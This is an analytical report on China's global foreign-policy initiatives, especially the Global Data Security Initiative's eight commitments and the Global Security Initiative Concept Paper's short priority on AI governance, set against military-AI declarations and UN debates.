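# China's Global Security Initiative and Global Data Security Initiative in its AI diplomacy

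## China's global initiatives and what they are for

Since 2020 the Chinese government has put forward a series of foreign-policy proposals called "global initiatives". Four of them each cover a whole field of international affairs: the Global Development Initiative (GDI), the Global Security Initiative (GSI), the Global Civilization Initiative (GCI) and the Global Governance Initiative (GGI). Others, such as the Global Data Security Initiative (GDSI) and the Global AI Governance Initiative, deal with a single issue. Chinese diplomats use the language of these proposals when they discuss artificial intelligence. In November 2025, Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, urged Asia-Pacific leaders to back a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). He hoped it would supply the world with AI "public goods" (Fudan University, 2026), a term taken from the initiatives.

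### What an initiative is

An initiative is a public call for other governments to support a set of principles. A Chinese leader or minister announces the principles, usually in a speech, and Chinese diplomats then seek endorsements. Supporters take on no treaty obligations and follow no membership procedure, so no clear line separates them from other states. By contrast, the International Organization for Mediation, a Hong Kong body that China helped to found, rests on a convention, so it is clear which states are parties. According to the State Council Information Office's *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a government white paper, 33 countries signed the convention on 30 May 2025, and it entered into force three months later.

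Governments can easily express support with a favourable sentence in a speech or joint communiqué. Joining a "Group of Friends", an informal caucus of states at the UN, and signing a cooperation document with Beijing are separate steps. *China's Three Global Initiatives*, compiled from the annual reports of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, reports that 17 Arab countries had endorsed the Global Development Initiative but only 12 had joined its Group of Friends.

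Xinhua's *GDI Group of Friends reaffirms UN's role in global development cooperation* (2026) shows what such a group does. In July 2026, a Chinese diplomat, Sun Lei, read out the group's joint statement at a UN forum on sustainable development. The group urged progress on the World Bank's review of its shareholdings and on the realignment of quotas at the International Monetary Fund, both of which affect how much influence developing countries have in those institutions. China makes the same two demands in its own name in the white paper, and the group lets a Chinese diplomat make them on behalf of dozens of states.

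The initiatives have a firmer standing inside China than abroad, where their principles do not bind supporters. The first three appear in China's 2023 Foreign Relations Law, and the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that the Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 incorporates all four broad initiatives. Chinese officials therefore have a domestic mandate to promote these principles.

### The order in which they came

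| Date | Event | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | China announces the GDSI | Single issue: data |
| 21 September 2021 | Xi proposes the GDI to the UN General Assembly | Broad: development |
| 21 April 2022 | Xi proposes the GSI at the Boao Forum, a conference in southern China | Broad: security |
| 21 February 2023 | China publishes the GSI Concept Paper | Elaborates the GSI |
| 15 March 2023 | Xi proposes the GCI to a meeting of political parties | Broad: culture and values |
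| October 2023 | China announces the Global AI Governance Initiative | Single issue: AI |
| 1 September 2025 | Xi proposes the GGI | Broad: international institutions |
| July 2026 | 29 countries sign WAICO's founding agreement | An organisation, not an initiative |

The GDSI came a year before the first of the broad initiatives and 19 months before the GSI, which seems closest to it in subject, so it was not drafted to carry out a framework that Xi had already announced. Chinese officials added it to the framework later. In the 2026 white paper, the State Council Information Office covers the GSI in a passage on peacekeeping, nuclear policy, mediation and crime. It lists the GDSI separately, among "public goods" that include the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's annual internet conference and a later proposal on cross-border data flows.

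The four broad initiatives have a clearer official division of labour. NUDT's *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2026), a copy of the GGI's concept paper on the website of a Chinese military university, assigns each initiative a field. The GDI is for cooperation on development, the GSI for dialogue over international disputes, the GCI for exchange among civilizations and the GGI for the reform of global institutions. According to the paper, governments can pursue all four at once.

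### The Global Development Initiative

Xi presented the GDI as a way to speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 targets on issues such as poverty, health and the environment that UN members adopted in 2015 and aim to meet by 2030. Its principles include putting development first, leaving no country behind, relying on innovation and getting concrete results. It covers eight areas, including poverty reduction, food security, vaccines and the digital economy. Its projects are small compared with the railways and ports of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's older infrastructure programme, and Chinese agencies often run them jointly with UN bodies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites an analyst, Chen Yunnan, who sees this as an advantage because the GDI has avoided the accusations about debt and environmental damage made against the Belt and Road.

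The current figures on the GDI come from the Chinese government. China Daily's *More support pledged as GDI marks fifth year* (2026) reports most of them from Foreign Minister Wang Yi's remarks at a fifth-anniversary meeting on 28 July 2026. Wang said that more than 130 countries and international organisations support the initiative and that nearly 100 have signed cooperation documents. He also said that China has mobilised over $23 billion for more than 1,800 projects and trained more than 200,000 people. Xinhua's *Global Development Initiative wins acclaim for delivering tangible benefits worldwide* (2026) adds that the Group of Friends has grown from about 55 countries in the initiative's first year to 88.

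The figure of 130 includes organisations as well as states. "Mobilised" money is not the same as Chinese grants; the white paper refers to funds "of various types", and the one dedicated Chinese fund it names holds $4 billion. In June 2026 the State Council Information Office put the number of people trained within the GDI at 80,000, but six weeks later Wang gave a figure two and a half times as large. Presumably the two totals cover different programmes.

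### The Global Civilization Initiative

The GCI is about values. In the speech that launched it, Xi called for respect for the diversity of civilizations and asked countries to "refrain from imposing their own values or models on others". In practice, it has mostly consisted of exchanges among political parties, universities, think tanks, local governments and media. For example, the Communist Party offered to bring 200 Arab politicians, researchers and journalists to China each year. In 2024, Xi also set a target of 10 million tourist visits between China and the Arab countries over five years.

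Support for the GCI is harder to measure than support for the GDI. The State Council Information Office gives totals of supporters for the GDI and the GGI (nearly 160 countries and organisations for the latter) but none for the GCI. Instead, it cites a UN General Assembly resolution and a ministerial meeting. The resolution, adopted unanimously on 7 June 2024, made 10 June the International Day for Dialogue among Civilizations. It had over 80 co-sponsoring countries, according to Xinhua's *Int'l day for dialogue among civilizations marked at UN organizations* (2026). The meeting, held in Beijing in July 2025, had more than 600 guests from about 140 countries and regions. Neither amounts to an endorsement of the GCI, because a government can vote for a day of dialogue or send someone to a conference and still hold that human rights are universal.

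### The vocabulary

Several terms recur in Chinese texts on security, data and AI, and some of them do not carry over well into English.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "security" and "safety". English-speaking AI specialists usually distinguish the two, using "safety" for harm from accidents or from a system's own behaviour and "security" for threats from attackers and hostile states. A translator has to pick one. The white paper's English text describes AI governance as guarding "the red line of security and ethics". "Security" here almost certainly translates *anquan*, so readers cannot tell from the English alone whether the drafters meant security, safety or both.

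Data sovereignty is a state's claim to jurisdiction over data located in its territory. Suppose an American company keeps Kenyan hospital records on servers in Nairobi. Under this principle, an American court that wants the records should go through the Kenyan government rather than order the company to hand them over.

China prefers multilateral rule-making, in which governments set the rules, to multistakeholder rule-making, in which companies and civil society also take part. The body that coordinates the internet's domain names uses the multistakeholder approach. The State Council Information Office defines the essence of multilateralism as collective decision-making "among all countries". It mentions non-governmental organisations as a source of "resources and strengths" for governments to pool, but doesn't give them a vote.

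Nearly every document uses two stock phrases. "Extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" was a Belt and Road slogan before it became a general formula. Officially, it means that all countries should discuss global affairs, build the institutions and share the benefits. A "community with a shared future for humanity" is Xi's name for the goal that the four broad initiatives serve. The white paper describes countries as being aboard one giant ship instead of some 190 small boats. Neither phrase specifies what a government should do in a particular dispute, which helps explain why so many governments can endorse them.

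The last term, frame, is used by analysts, not Chinese officials. It means a way of presenting an issue that defines the problem, who causes it and how to remedy it. In the white paper's account of the GSI, the problem is a "peace deficit", the cause is that "certain countries" seek absolute security at the expense of others, and the remedy is the GSI. For the GCI, the problem is hostility between value systems, which "some countries" stoke, and the remedy is exchange among civilizations. The white paper does not name these countries, but elsewhere it refers to "a certain major power" that has quit international organisations and paralysed dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization, which plainly means the United States. A government that accepts this account of the problem and its cause has already conceded a good deal before discussing any policy.

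### Two readings of their purpose

Chinese officials describe the initiatives as public goods. In economics, a public good is something everyone can use without leaving less for others, such as the light from a lighthouse. The State Council Information Office uses the term more loosely, for climate pledges, medical teams, AI training workshops and the GGI. Officials argue that developing countries have too little say in international institutions, that powerful states ignore the UN Charter, and that nearly 80 percent of the development targets that can be assessed are moving slowly or going backwards. In their view, existing institutions do not fill these deficits in development, security and governance, so China, as a responsible major country, contributes ideas, money and places to meet. NUDT's copy of the GGI concept paper explicitly denies that reform means overturning the existing order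 or building a second one outside it.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reads the same documents as a blueprint for replacing the order led by the United States and its allies. It thinks Beijing wants an order in which China has the leading role, other states respect and perhaps copy its one-party system, and governments are no longer judged by standards of human rights and democracy. In its view, China uses the GDI to borrow the UN's legitimacy for Chinese aims, the GSI to discredit American alliances, and the GCI to present universal values as local customs.

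Both parties have a stake in the answer. The white paper is advocacy. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the national security implications of trade with China, and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the commission's stance as generally hardline in *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*. China's gain in influence doesn't settle the question either, since a state can supply something useful and also benefit from it, as the United States did with the Marshall Plan. Better evidence has to come from cases where the two readings predict different outcomes.

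Money is one such case. If the initiatives are public goods, they should bring new resources, including to countries that decline to praise them or that vote against China at the UN. If the aim is political, aid should go to countries that endorse the initiatives. The published totals for the GDI cannot settle this, because they do not separate new projects from relabelled ones or show how spending relates to political support. The commission did find one programme, a clean energy partnership, that Chinese officials had brought under the GDI without explaining what would change. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), a comment from the London research institute, notes that the white paper contains no major new financial commitments. That weakens the public-goods reading, though $23 billion is still a significant sum.

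China's treatment of the UN is evidence against the commission's word "replace". China's share of the UN's regular budget has risen from under 1 percent in 2000 to over 20 percent in 2025, and Chatham House concludes that Beijing wants to reshape the UN system and is not proposing an alternative to it. A narrower version of the commission's claim, that China wants to keep the institutions and change the standards they apply, fits this evidence better. Support for that version would be UN texts in which Chinese phrases take the place of references to individual rights, or governments that cite the GCI to turn away human rights investigators.

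According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), China does not keep to its own principles when they conflict with its interests. The commission contrasts China's claim to be the responsible steward of international order with its use of economic coercion and of its hold over supply chains. This conduct counts against the official reading, but it does not establish that China has a blueprint, since great powers often break rules that they sincerely want others to follow. The commission's own research also found that many governments in the Middle East were not aware of the initiatives, even though Chinese diplomats had repeatedly worked them into communiqués there, which fits poorly with the blueprint theory.

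The most plausible account lies between the two. Chatham House suggests that China wants normative power, or influence over how others think about sovereignty, development and security, without the burdens the United States once took on to lead. The spread of China's stock phrases is consistent with this. Xinhua's *Vienna's Group of Friends of Global Governance reaffirms support for Global Governance* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a caucus formed in Vienna five months earlier, at China's prompting, marked the GGI's first anniversary with a joint statement. The statement included both "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" and the "community with a shared future for humanity". The signatories gave up nothing by repeating these phrases, so the statement is poor evidence of how they would act if a Chinese proposal required money or changes to their laws.

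## The 2020 Global Data Security Initiative

Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the GDSI on 8 September 2020 in a speech to a seminar on digital governance. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Chinese Side Proposes a Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020), he hoped it would become a basis for international rules. He also complained that some governments politicise security, apply double standards and slander others. He named no country, but he plainly meant the United States.

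Five weeks earlier, on 5 August, the US State Department had expanded its Clean Network programme, which aimed to exclude Chinese technology from telecommunications networks, app stores, cloud services and undersea cables. The programme had begun that April with a rule on 5G traffic at American diplomatic missions, according to a State Department timeline. In text reproduced by the trade publication Converge Digest, the department argued for a "Clean Cloud" that would keep sensitive data off systems that foreign adversaries could reach through "companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, and Tencent". The department said that more than 30 countries had signed up, but *China's New Data Security Initiative* (Hofman, 2020) called this figure unverified. Outside China, the Internet Society, which campaigns for an open internet, accused Washington of considering policies that would fragment the internet.

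The American case rested on the fear that Beijing could demand data from any Chinese company. Wang replied that China had never asked its companies to hand over overseas data in breach of other countries' laws, and never would. No official called the GDSI a reply to the Clean Network, but *Chinese initiative calls for peace, security, openness, cooperation and order* (Lu, 2020), an article by a Chinese scholar in a state magazine, did. According to *China Proposes 'Global Data Security Initiative'* (2020), a translation from Stanford University's DigiChina project, the initiative also had two older targets. These were American spying of the kind that Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed in 2013, and the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets US authorities compel American technology companies to produce data even if they store it abroad.

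### The eight commitments

The full text, in Xinhua's *Global Initiative on Data Security* (2020), contains six commitments for states and two for companies. China asked governments to confirm them through bilateral, regional and international agreements.

| For | Commitment | Example of what it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| States | Treat data security objectively and on evidence; keep technology supply chains open, secure and stable | Banning a supplier's 5G equipment because of its nationality alone |
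| States | Oppose impairing or stealing important data of other states' critical infrastructure, or using it against their security | Hacking a foreign power company for its grid plans |
| States | Prevent abuses of personal information; oppose mass surveillance of other states and unauthorised collection of their personal information | Collecting a foreign country's phone records in bulk |
| States | Encourage companies to obey local law; do not ask domestic companies to store overseas data at home | Ordering a ride-hailing company to send its foreign trip records to its home country |
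| States | Respect other states' jurisdiction over data; do not obtain data there through companies or individuals without those states' permission | Telling a head office to pull files from a subsidiary abroad |
| States | Obtain overseas data for law enforcement through judicial assistance or agreements that respect third states | Ordering a cloud company to hand police the emails it holds abroad |
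| Companies | Do not install backdoors to obtain data illegally or to control users' devices | Selling a router with a secret account for its maker |
| Companies | Do not exploit users' dependence or force upgrades; promptly disclose serious flaws and offer remedies | Disabling old phones until their owners install new software |

The initiative's commitments are narrow. The surveillance commitment covers only surveillance of other states, so it does not limit how closely a government watches its own population. The storage commitment bars a government from bringing overseas data home but still lets it require companies to keep domestic data in the country. China has strict requirements of this kind, so it gave up little by making the storage commitment.

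The text does not mention artificial intelligence. Its commitments would apply to data that an AI system collects or learns from, as they would to any other data, but none of them covers how the system behaves.

### A Chinese cloud company with foreign data

Suppose the Kenyan hospitals from the earlier example move their records to a Chinese cloud company with servers in Nairobi.

Under the storage commitment, Beijing should not ask the company to keep the records in China. The company could still choose to make a backup there if Kenyan law allowed it, because the commitment restrains only governments. That backup would not be data "located in other states", so the commitment on access would not clearly protect it. Kenyan courts and police could also have trouble obtaining it. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts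 or police without official approval, according to Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*.

While the records remain only in Nairobi, Beijing needs Kenya's permission to obtain them through the company. The text does not specify which Kenyan official can give permission, whether it must be public, or whether one blanket agreement is enough. The hospitals and their patients have no say. Wang's spoken pledge is even looser because he ruled out only requests that break another country's law. If Kenya had no law against such transfers, Beijing could request the records without Kenya's permission, which would break the written commitment but not Wang's pledge.

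Chinese police investigating a fraud should go through the Kenyan authorities. The text has no separate rule for intelligence officers, who would presumably need Kenya's permission like any other part of the Chinese state.

Under the GDSI, a company should not build a backdoor to obtain data "illegally", but the text does not specify whose law applies. If Chinese law required secret access and Kenyan law forbade it, each government could call its own position lawful. The GDSI also does not provide for inspections, a duty to report government requests or a body to hear complaints, so it would give Kenya no way to check whether the company had complied.

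### How China sought support

In the initiative's first week, Wang raised it with Southeast Asian ministers and with Russia, and on 12 September Kazakhstan agreed to help advance it, according to CGTN's *China, Kazakhstan vow to jointly safeguard global data security* (2020).

DigiChina's *China's 'Global Data Security Initiative'* (2022) compares how Xi varied his message on the GDSI at three summits in November 2020. On 10 November he presented it to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), a security grouping whose members are mostly autocracies, as a way to build a peaceful, secure and orderly cyberspace, and did not link it to the digital economy. A week later, at a summit of the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), he repeated this and added the healthy growth of the digital economy. At the G20 on 21 November he put the economy first and promised an open,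 non-discriminatory environment for business. The differences amounted to a sentence or two, and any diplomat would talk about growth at the G20. But the GDSI suited both the SCO and the G20 because its drafters had never settled how to balance security against openness.

China reached its first agreement with a regional organisation, the Arab League, on 29 March 2021. The joint text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021), copies most of the GDSI word for word. However, it omits the commitment not to make companies store overseas data at home and the phrase "mass surveillance", and it replaces the ban on backdoors with a general ban on exploiting products to obtain data illegally. These changes, whoever asked for them, removed one of the few clauses that restrained Beijing's handling of data from abroad. The text keeps the requirement to get the other state's permission.

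The foreign ministers of China and five Central Asian states adopted another version in June 2022. Li (2022) explains in *China's Data Security Cooperation Initiatives and Their Implications* that this version went further on storage, saying that companies should store data in the countries where they operate. Under that wording, the cloud company would be expected to keep the hospital records in Kenya. The ministers also recognised the UN's leading role in governing cyberspace and allowed companies to force upgrades that protect users' property and the public interest. A summary by Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, includes commitments against surveillance of other countries' citizens and against backdoors, so the ministers did not repeat the Arab League's cuts.

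Between these agreements, China promoted the GDSI much less. DigiChina lists nine occasions when officials promoted it or foreign governments responded to it between September and November 2020, but only two in all of 2021. The list is incomplete (it omits the Kazakh meeting), but a few missing entries could not explain so large a drop. Li argues that the Central Asian agreement showed China had not given up on the initiative.

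By March 2022, DigiChina counted Russia, Tanzania, Pakistan, Ecuador, the Arab League and the countries of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, as supporters. A few months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Evolving Data Governance Regime* (2022) named the leaders of Tanzania, the Philippines, Russia and Ecuador as endorsers. Both lists define support loosely. The Philippine foreign secretary, speaking for ASEAN, had said that the proposal reflected common concerns and that ASEAN countries attached great importance to it, while Ecuador had "positively commented". Both remarks were made public through Chinese government accounts, and neither amounted to accepting the eight commitments. The Arab League and Central Asian texts are much firmer evidence of support, though each changed the terms.

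Wendy Wu of the *South China Morning Post* reported in 2021 that Western governments had largely backed the Clean Network instead of the Global Data Security Initiative.

### Its place in Chinese policy since 2022

The Chinese government has not withdrawn or formally replaced the GDSI. The 2023 GSI Concept Paper endorses it. Cory notes that the "Data Twenty Articles", China's main policy document on data markets, makes the GDSI the basis for international cooperation on data.

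In November 2024 China published a second proposal, the Global Cross-border Data Flow Cooperation Initiative. It supports the free flow of data as long as this does not harm national security, public interests or privacy. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, points out two differences from the GDSI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the work instead of the Foreign Ministry, and the drafters left out government access to data, the question that had prompted Wang's pledge. In the newsletter's view, the new proposal summarizes China's existing rules on data exports.

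Officials have since used the two together. In November 2024, a statement from the World Internet Conference, China's annual internet forum, called for support for both. *China's Initiative on Deepening China-ASEAN Cooperation on Digital Governance* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026) uses both as the basis for special arrangements on data flows with Southeast Asia. The government's June 2026 white paper also lists both.

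However, some of the newest and most prominent statements do not mention the GDSI. In March 2026, China launched the World Data Organization, a non-governmental body in Beijing with more than 200 members. Xinhua's *Chinese vice-premier calls for enhancing global data governance* (2026) reports the main speech at its founding assembly without mentioning the GDSI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which Chinese diplomats submitted to a new UN forum on cybersecurity in July, cites "the four global initiatives" but not the GDSI.

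It nonetheless keeps some of the GDSI's language that protects Chinese exporters, calling on governments to treat security in a "fact-based, comprehensive and objective manner" and to keep supply chains "open, secure and stable". It also adds a principle of "digital sovereignty", which includes each country's right to choose its own AI products without having to take sides. But it omits the commitments that restrain the Chinese state, which cover overseas storage, government access through companies and backdoors.

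### The commitments against conduct

Critics of Wang's pledge begin with Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law". In December 2020, three months after the pledge, the US Department of Homeland Security warned that Chinese data-centre operators might have to share data secretly with Beijing, even where the host country's law forbade it. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, reads the article more narrowly and doubts that its drafters meant to make companies gather information. Cory, a consultant who favours US-led rules on digital trade, quotes both readings. He thinks the exact limits of the duty matter less than the fact that China has no independent court to enforce them and does not require requests to be disclosed.

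This is a strong reason not to rely on the pledge, but it does not prove that China broke it. Cory accepts that public evidence cannot settle whether Beijing sets out to collect foreign data through Chinese companies. American companies also face compulsory demands, including for data abroad, but unlike Chinese companies, they can contest them in court. The big American cloud providers also publish reports on how many demands they receive, and Cory found no comparable reports from the major Chinese platforms in Southeast Asia.

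Hacking accusations against China bear on the GDSI's commitments on infrastructure and surveillance. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies said that a Chinese state-sponsored group, Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of US communications, energy, transport and water operators, in some cases at least five years earlier. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. In August 2025, agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of a worldwide campaign against telecommunications companies, which overlapped with activity known as Salt Typhoon. If the accusation is true, the campaign is close to the unauthorised collection of personal information that the GDSI opposes.

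China denies both charges and makes its own against the United States. In 2024 its national computer virus centre dismissed Volt Typhoon as an American invention and blamed ransomware criminals for the activity. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the centre that keeps China's standard time, on which its finance, power and transport networks depend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the infrastructure intrusions at a private meeting with American counterparts and linked them to US support for Taiwan. The remarks were ambiguous, but they weaken the denial. The Snowden documents leave little doubt that the United States has conducted the kind of mass surveillance the GDSI condemns.

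The GDSI cannot resolve these disputes because it commits states to handling data security on the basis of evidence, its first commitment, but names nobody to judge that evidence. Each government treats its own findings as sufficient. The Foreign Ministry's July 2026 position paper opposes cyber sabotage of critical infrastructure, including energy, transport, water and defence industry, but drops the GDSI's explicit opposition to stealing such infrastructure's data. An intruder who copied a power company's plans and waited inside its network would not clearly breach the new rule on sabotage until the damage began.

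## The 2023 Global Security Initiative Concept Paper and its paragraph on AI

For ten months after Xi proposed the GSI in April 2022, it consisted of his speech and articles by Chinese diplomats promoting it. The Foreign Ministry added detail on 21 February 2023 with *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023). The document contains six commitments, 20 priorities for cooperation and a list of forums in which China wants to pursue them. Priority 15 is about artificial intelligence.

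### The six commitments

China calls on states to:

1. Treat security as "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable", a formula Xi introduced in 2014.
2. Respect other countries' sovereignty and territorial integrity, and keep out of their internal affairs.
3. Abide by the UN Charter and reject "bloc confrontation", a phrase Chinese officials use for American alliances.
4. Take every country's legitimate security concerns seriously.
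5. Settle disputes through dialogue instead of war or sanctions.
6. Deal with threats such as terrorism, climate change and cyberattacks as well as military ones.

In *China's Global Security Initiative at Two*, the American political scientist Fravel (2024) traces most of the list to the "new security concept" that Jiang Zemin, then China's president, put forward in the mid-1990s. Fravel thinks the GSI is most specific about what it opposes, namely the United States and its alliances. The Concept Paper contains almost no criticism of Washington, but Xinhua released a report called "U.S. Hegemony and Its Perils" the day before the paper came out, and Fravel believes Beijing meant people to read the two together.

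### Indivisible security

The commitment on legitimate security concerns rests on indivisible security, the principle that no state should gain security at another's expense. Western and Soviet-bloc governments wrote the idea into the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement on European security. Freeman, Gill and McFarland (2024) write in *China’s Global Security Initiative Takes Shape in Southeast and Central Asia*, a report for the US Institute of Peace, that Vladimir Putin used the principle to justify invading Ukraine, arguing that NATO's expansion threatened Russia. China had used the term in joint statements with Russia since the 2000s, as Fravel points out, so it did not adopt the principle just to defend the invasion.

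In the Concept Paper, China extends the principle of indivisible security to four pairs that it treats as inseparable: one country's security and everyone's, military and non-military security, the right to security and the duties that come with it, and security and development.

Poverty can feed conflict, so development makes countries safer, and China proposes to resolve conflicts "through development". But if security and development are inseparable, a government that holds back another country's development also harms that country's security. The concept paper does not spell out this implication, but it fits China's domestic doctrine, which Xi calls the "comprehensive national security concept" and which treats the economy and technology as security matters alongside defence. Chinese authorities now explicitly link that doctrine to the GSI, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Recent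 Developments Underscore Beijing’s Global Security Ambitions*.

China does not say who should judge which security concerns are legitimate. Fravel sees a contradiction here, because when two states claim the same territory, each regards its own claim as a legitimate concern and the other's as a threat, and nobody can satisfy both. Ukraine is harder still, because the commitment on territorial integrity favours Kyiv, while the commitment on legitimate concerns gives Moscow grounds to demand a say in Ukraine's alliances. Fravel suspects that China often uses these terms to put its own interests or its partners' first.

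### Priority 15 and the other passages on technology

The Concept Paper mentions artificial intelligence by name only in priority 15, but other passages deal with technology. In priority 13, on information security, China endorses the GDSI, promises to follow up on the Arab League and Central Asian versions, and calls for global rules on digital governance. In priority 12, it asks for more study of how emerging technologies affect counter-terrorism. Priority 20 is mainly about climate change but includes keeping supply chains stable. In the section on platforms, China promises new international forums on subjects including cybersecurity and emerging technologies, but does not name hosts, members or dates.

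Priority 15 is two sentences long. China first calls for stronger international "security governance" of AI and other emerging technologies. It then cites two of its own position papers, offers more exchanges with other countries, and promises to promote "an international mechanism with broad participation" and to develop norms "based on extensive consensus".

Broad participation would give developing countries seats they lack in the G7 and in groups of American allies. A consensus rule would make it hard for a Western majority to impose standards on China, but it would also help the United States block standards that China wanted.

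The paragraph does not identify the risks, explain what the mechanism would do, or specify whether it would belong to the UN. It sets no deadline and no limit on any AI system, and it provides no way to verify compliance. If a government sold access to a model that had no safeguards and could help users design a biological weapon, the sale would not violate anything in priority 15.

The Concept Paper is more specific about some other fields than about AI, although it covers 20 fields and has little room for detail. It supports negotiations on a legal instrument for arms control in outer space, and it recommends a named set of biosecurity guidelines for scientists. Fravel argues that the GSI as a whole is deliberately vague. Almost every government can find something in it to support, and nobody can show that it has failed because it has no benchmarks.

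### The position papers behind priority 15

The two position papers contain more substance. China submitted the one on military AI in December 2021 to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asks states, especially major powers, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. It says that weapons should stay under human control, that operators should be able to suspend them at any time, and that a human should always bear final responsibility. The last paragraph, on trade, argues that because AI has civilian as well as military uses, governments should not overstretch the idea of national security or put up barriers to other countries' technological progress.

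The paper on AI ethics followed in November 2022 and deals mostly with civilian uses. China (2022) asks governments to make developers keep AI under human control, improve transparency, check data and algorithms for bias, and protect privacy. It also asks governments to plan for worst cases and prepare ways to compensate people. It wants each country to build an ethical system suited to its "national conditions", and any international agreement to respect the differences. A government could then decide, for instance, that facial recognition in every public square is ethical. China also opposes "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development. It published the paper six weeks after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports.

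Neither paper provides for international inspections or rules out a particular kind of weapon. China had gone further in July 2022, in a working paper that priority 15 does not cite. China (2022) proposed a legal ban on autonomous weapons that have five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout a mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would cover only weapons with all five, so it would not apply to a swarm of drones that chose and killed its own targets as long as the operators could call the swarm back. Each state would regulate such weapons in its own way. Few armed forces want a weapon they cannot stop, so the ban would restrict them little, but it would set a definite limit, which priority 15 does not.

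In the same working paper, China encouraged all countries to implement the GSI, which Xi had proposed three months earlier. Chinese diplomats had therefore connected the initiative with military AI well before the Concept Paper appeared.

### China and the declarations on military AI

In priority 15, China offered to work with others on norms for AI. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began, give some idea of how seriously to take that offer. The first took place a few days before the Concept Paper came out, and two more have followed. Each produced a legally non-binding declaration.

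| Summit | Declaration | States endorsing | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

This record comes mainly from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a research institute in Singapore. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the 2026 text at the summit. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45.

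The 20 principles agreed in A Coruña include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. China already advocates most of this. Its delegate, Li Chijiang, called at the summit for human control over weapons and respect for humanitarian law, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. One principle, sharing information on national oversight, goes beyond China's position papers, but the declaration asks for it only where national security allows.

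The explanation for China's refusal comes from Jin Liang, a reporter at *Beijing Daily*, not from the ministry. Jin argued that the principles were vague and hard to verify, that they could lock in the West's lead, and that China needed room to develop its own systems while it caught up. The objection to vagueness is hard to take at face value, because priority 15 is vaguer. The wish for freedom to develop weapons is more convincing, and Jin attributed much the same motive to the United States. China might also object that REAIM is not a UN process, but it endorsed the Hague text anyway.

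Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that governments in Seoul agreed that humans, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi and President Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China's refusal to sign was probably not a rejection of the idea itself. China has been less willing to support multilateral texts on the subject. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risks.

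China continued to call for human control at the UN and asked for testing based on levels of risk in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), submitted that April. A Chinese working paper that the United Nations (2025) published in November still cites both position papers. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons, in which China takes part, adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Two months later, a conference agreed only to continue talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

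Chinese officials used the phrase "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security in the April 2025 submission and in Li's remarks in Spain, but did not name the GSI in either. The phrase is poor evidence of the GSI's influence because it also appears in the 2021 position paper, which predates the initiative.

### The Security Council debate of July 2023

China invoked the GSI by name on 18 July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. According to the official record of the *9381st meeting* (2023), China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, cited the Concept Paper and repeated the offer in priority 15 almost word for word. He added that China was ready to work with others to implement the GDI, the GSI and the GCI.

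These references came at the end of the speech. Zhang mainly argued for five principles: putting ethics first, keeping AI safe and controllable, sharing its benefits fairly, staying open to cooperation and using it peacefully. He did not base any of them on the GSI, and much of their content came from the position papers. His speech was also more specific than priority 15, saying that humans must be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". The English record uses "safety" in this passage and "security" where Zhang cites the Concept Paper, most likely translating the same word, *anquan*.

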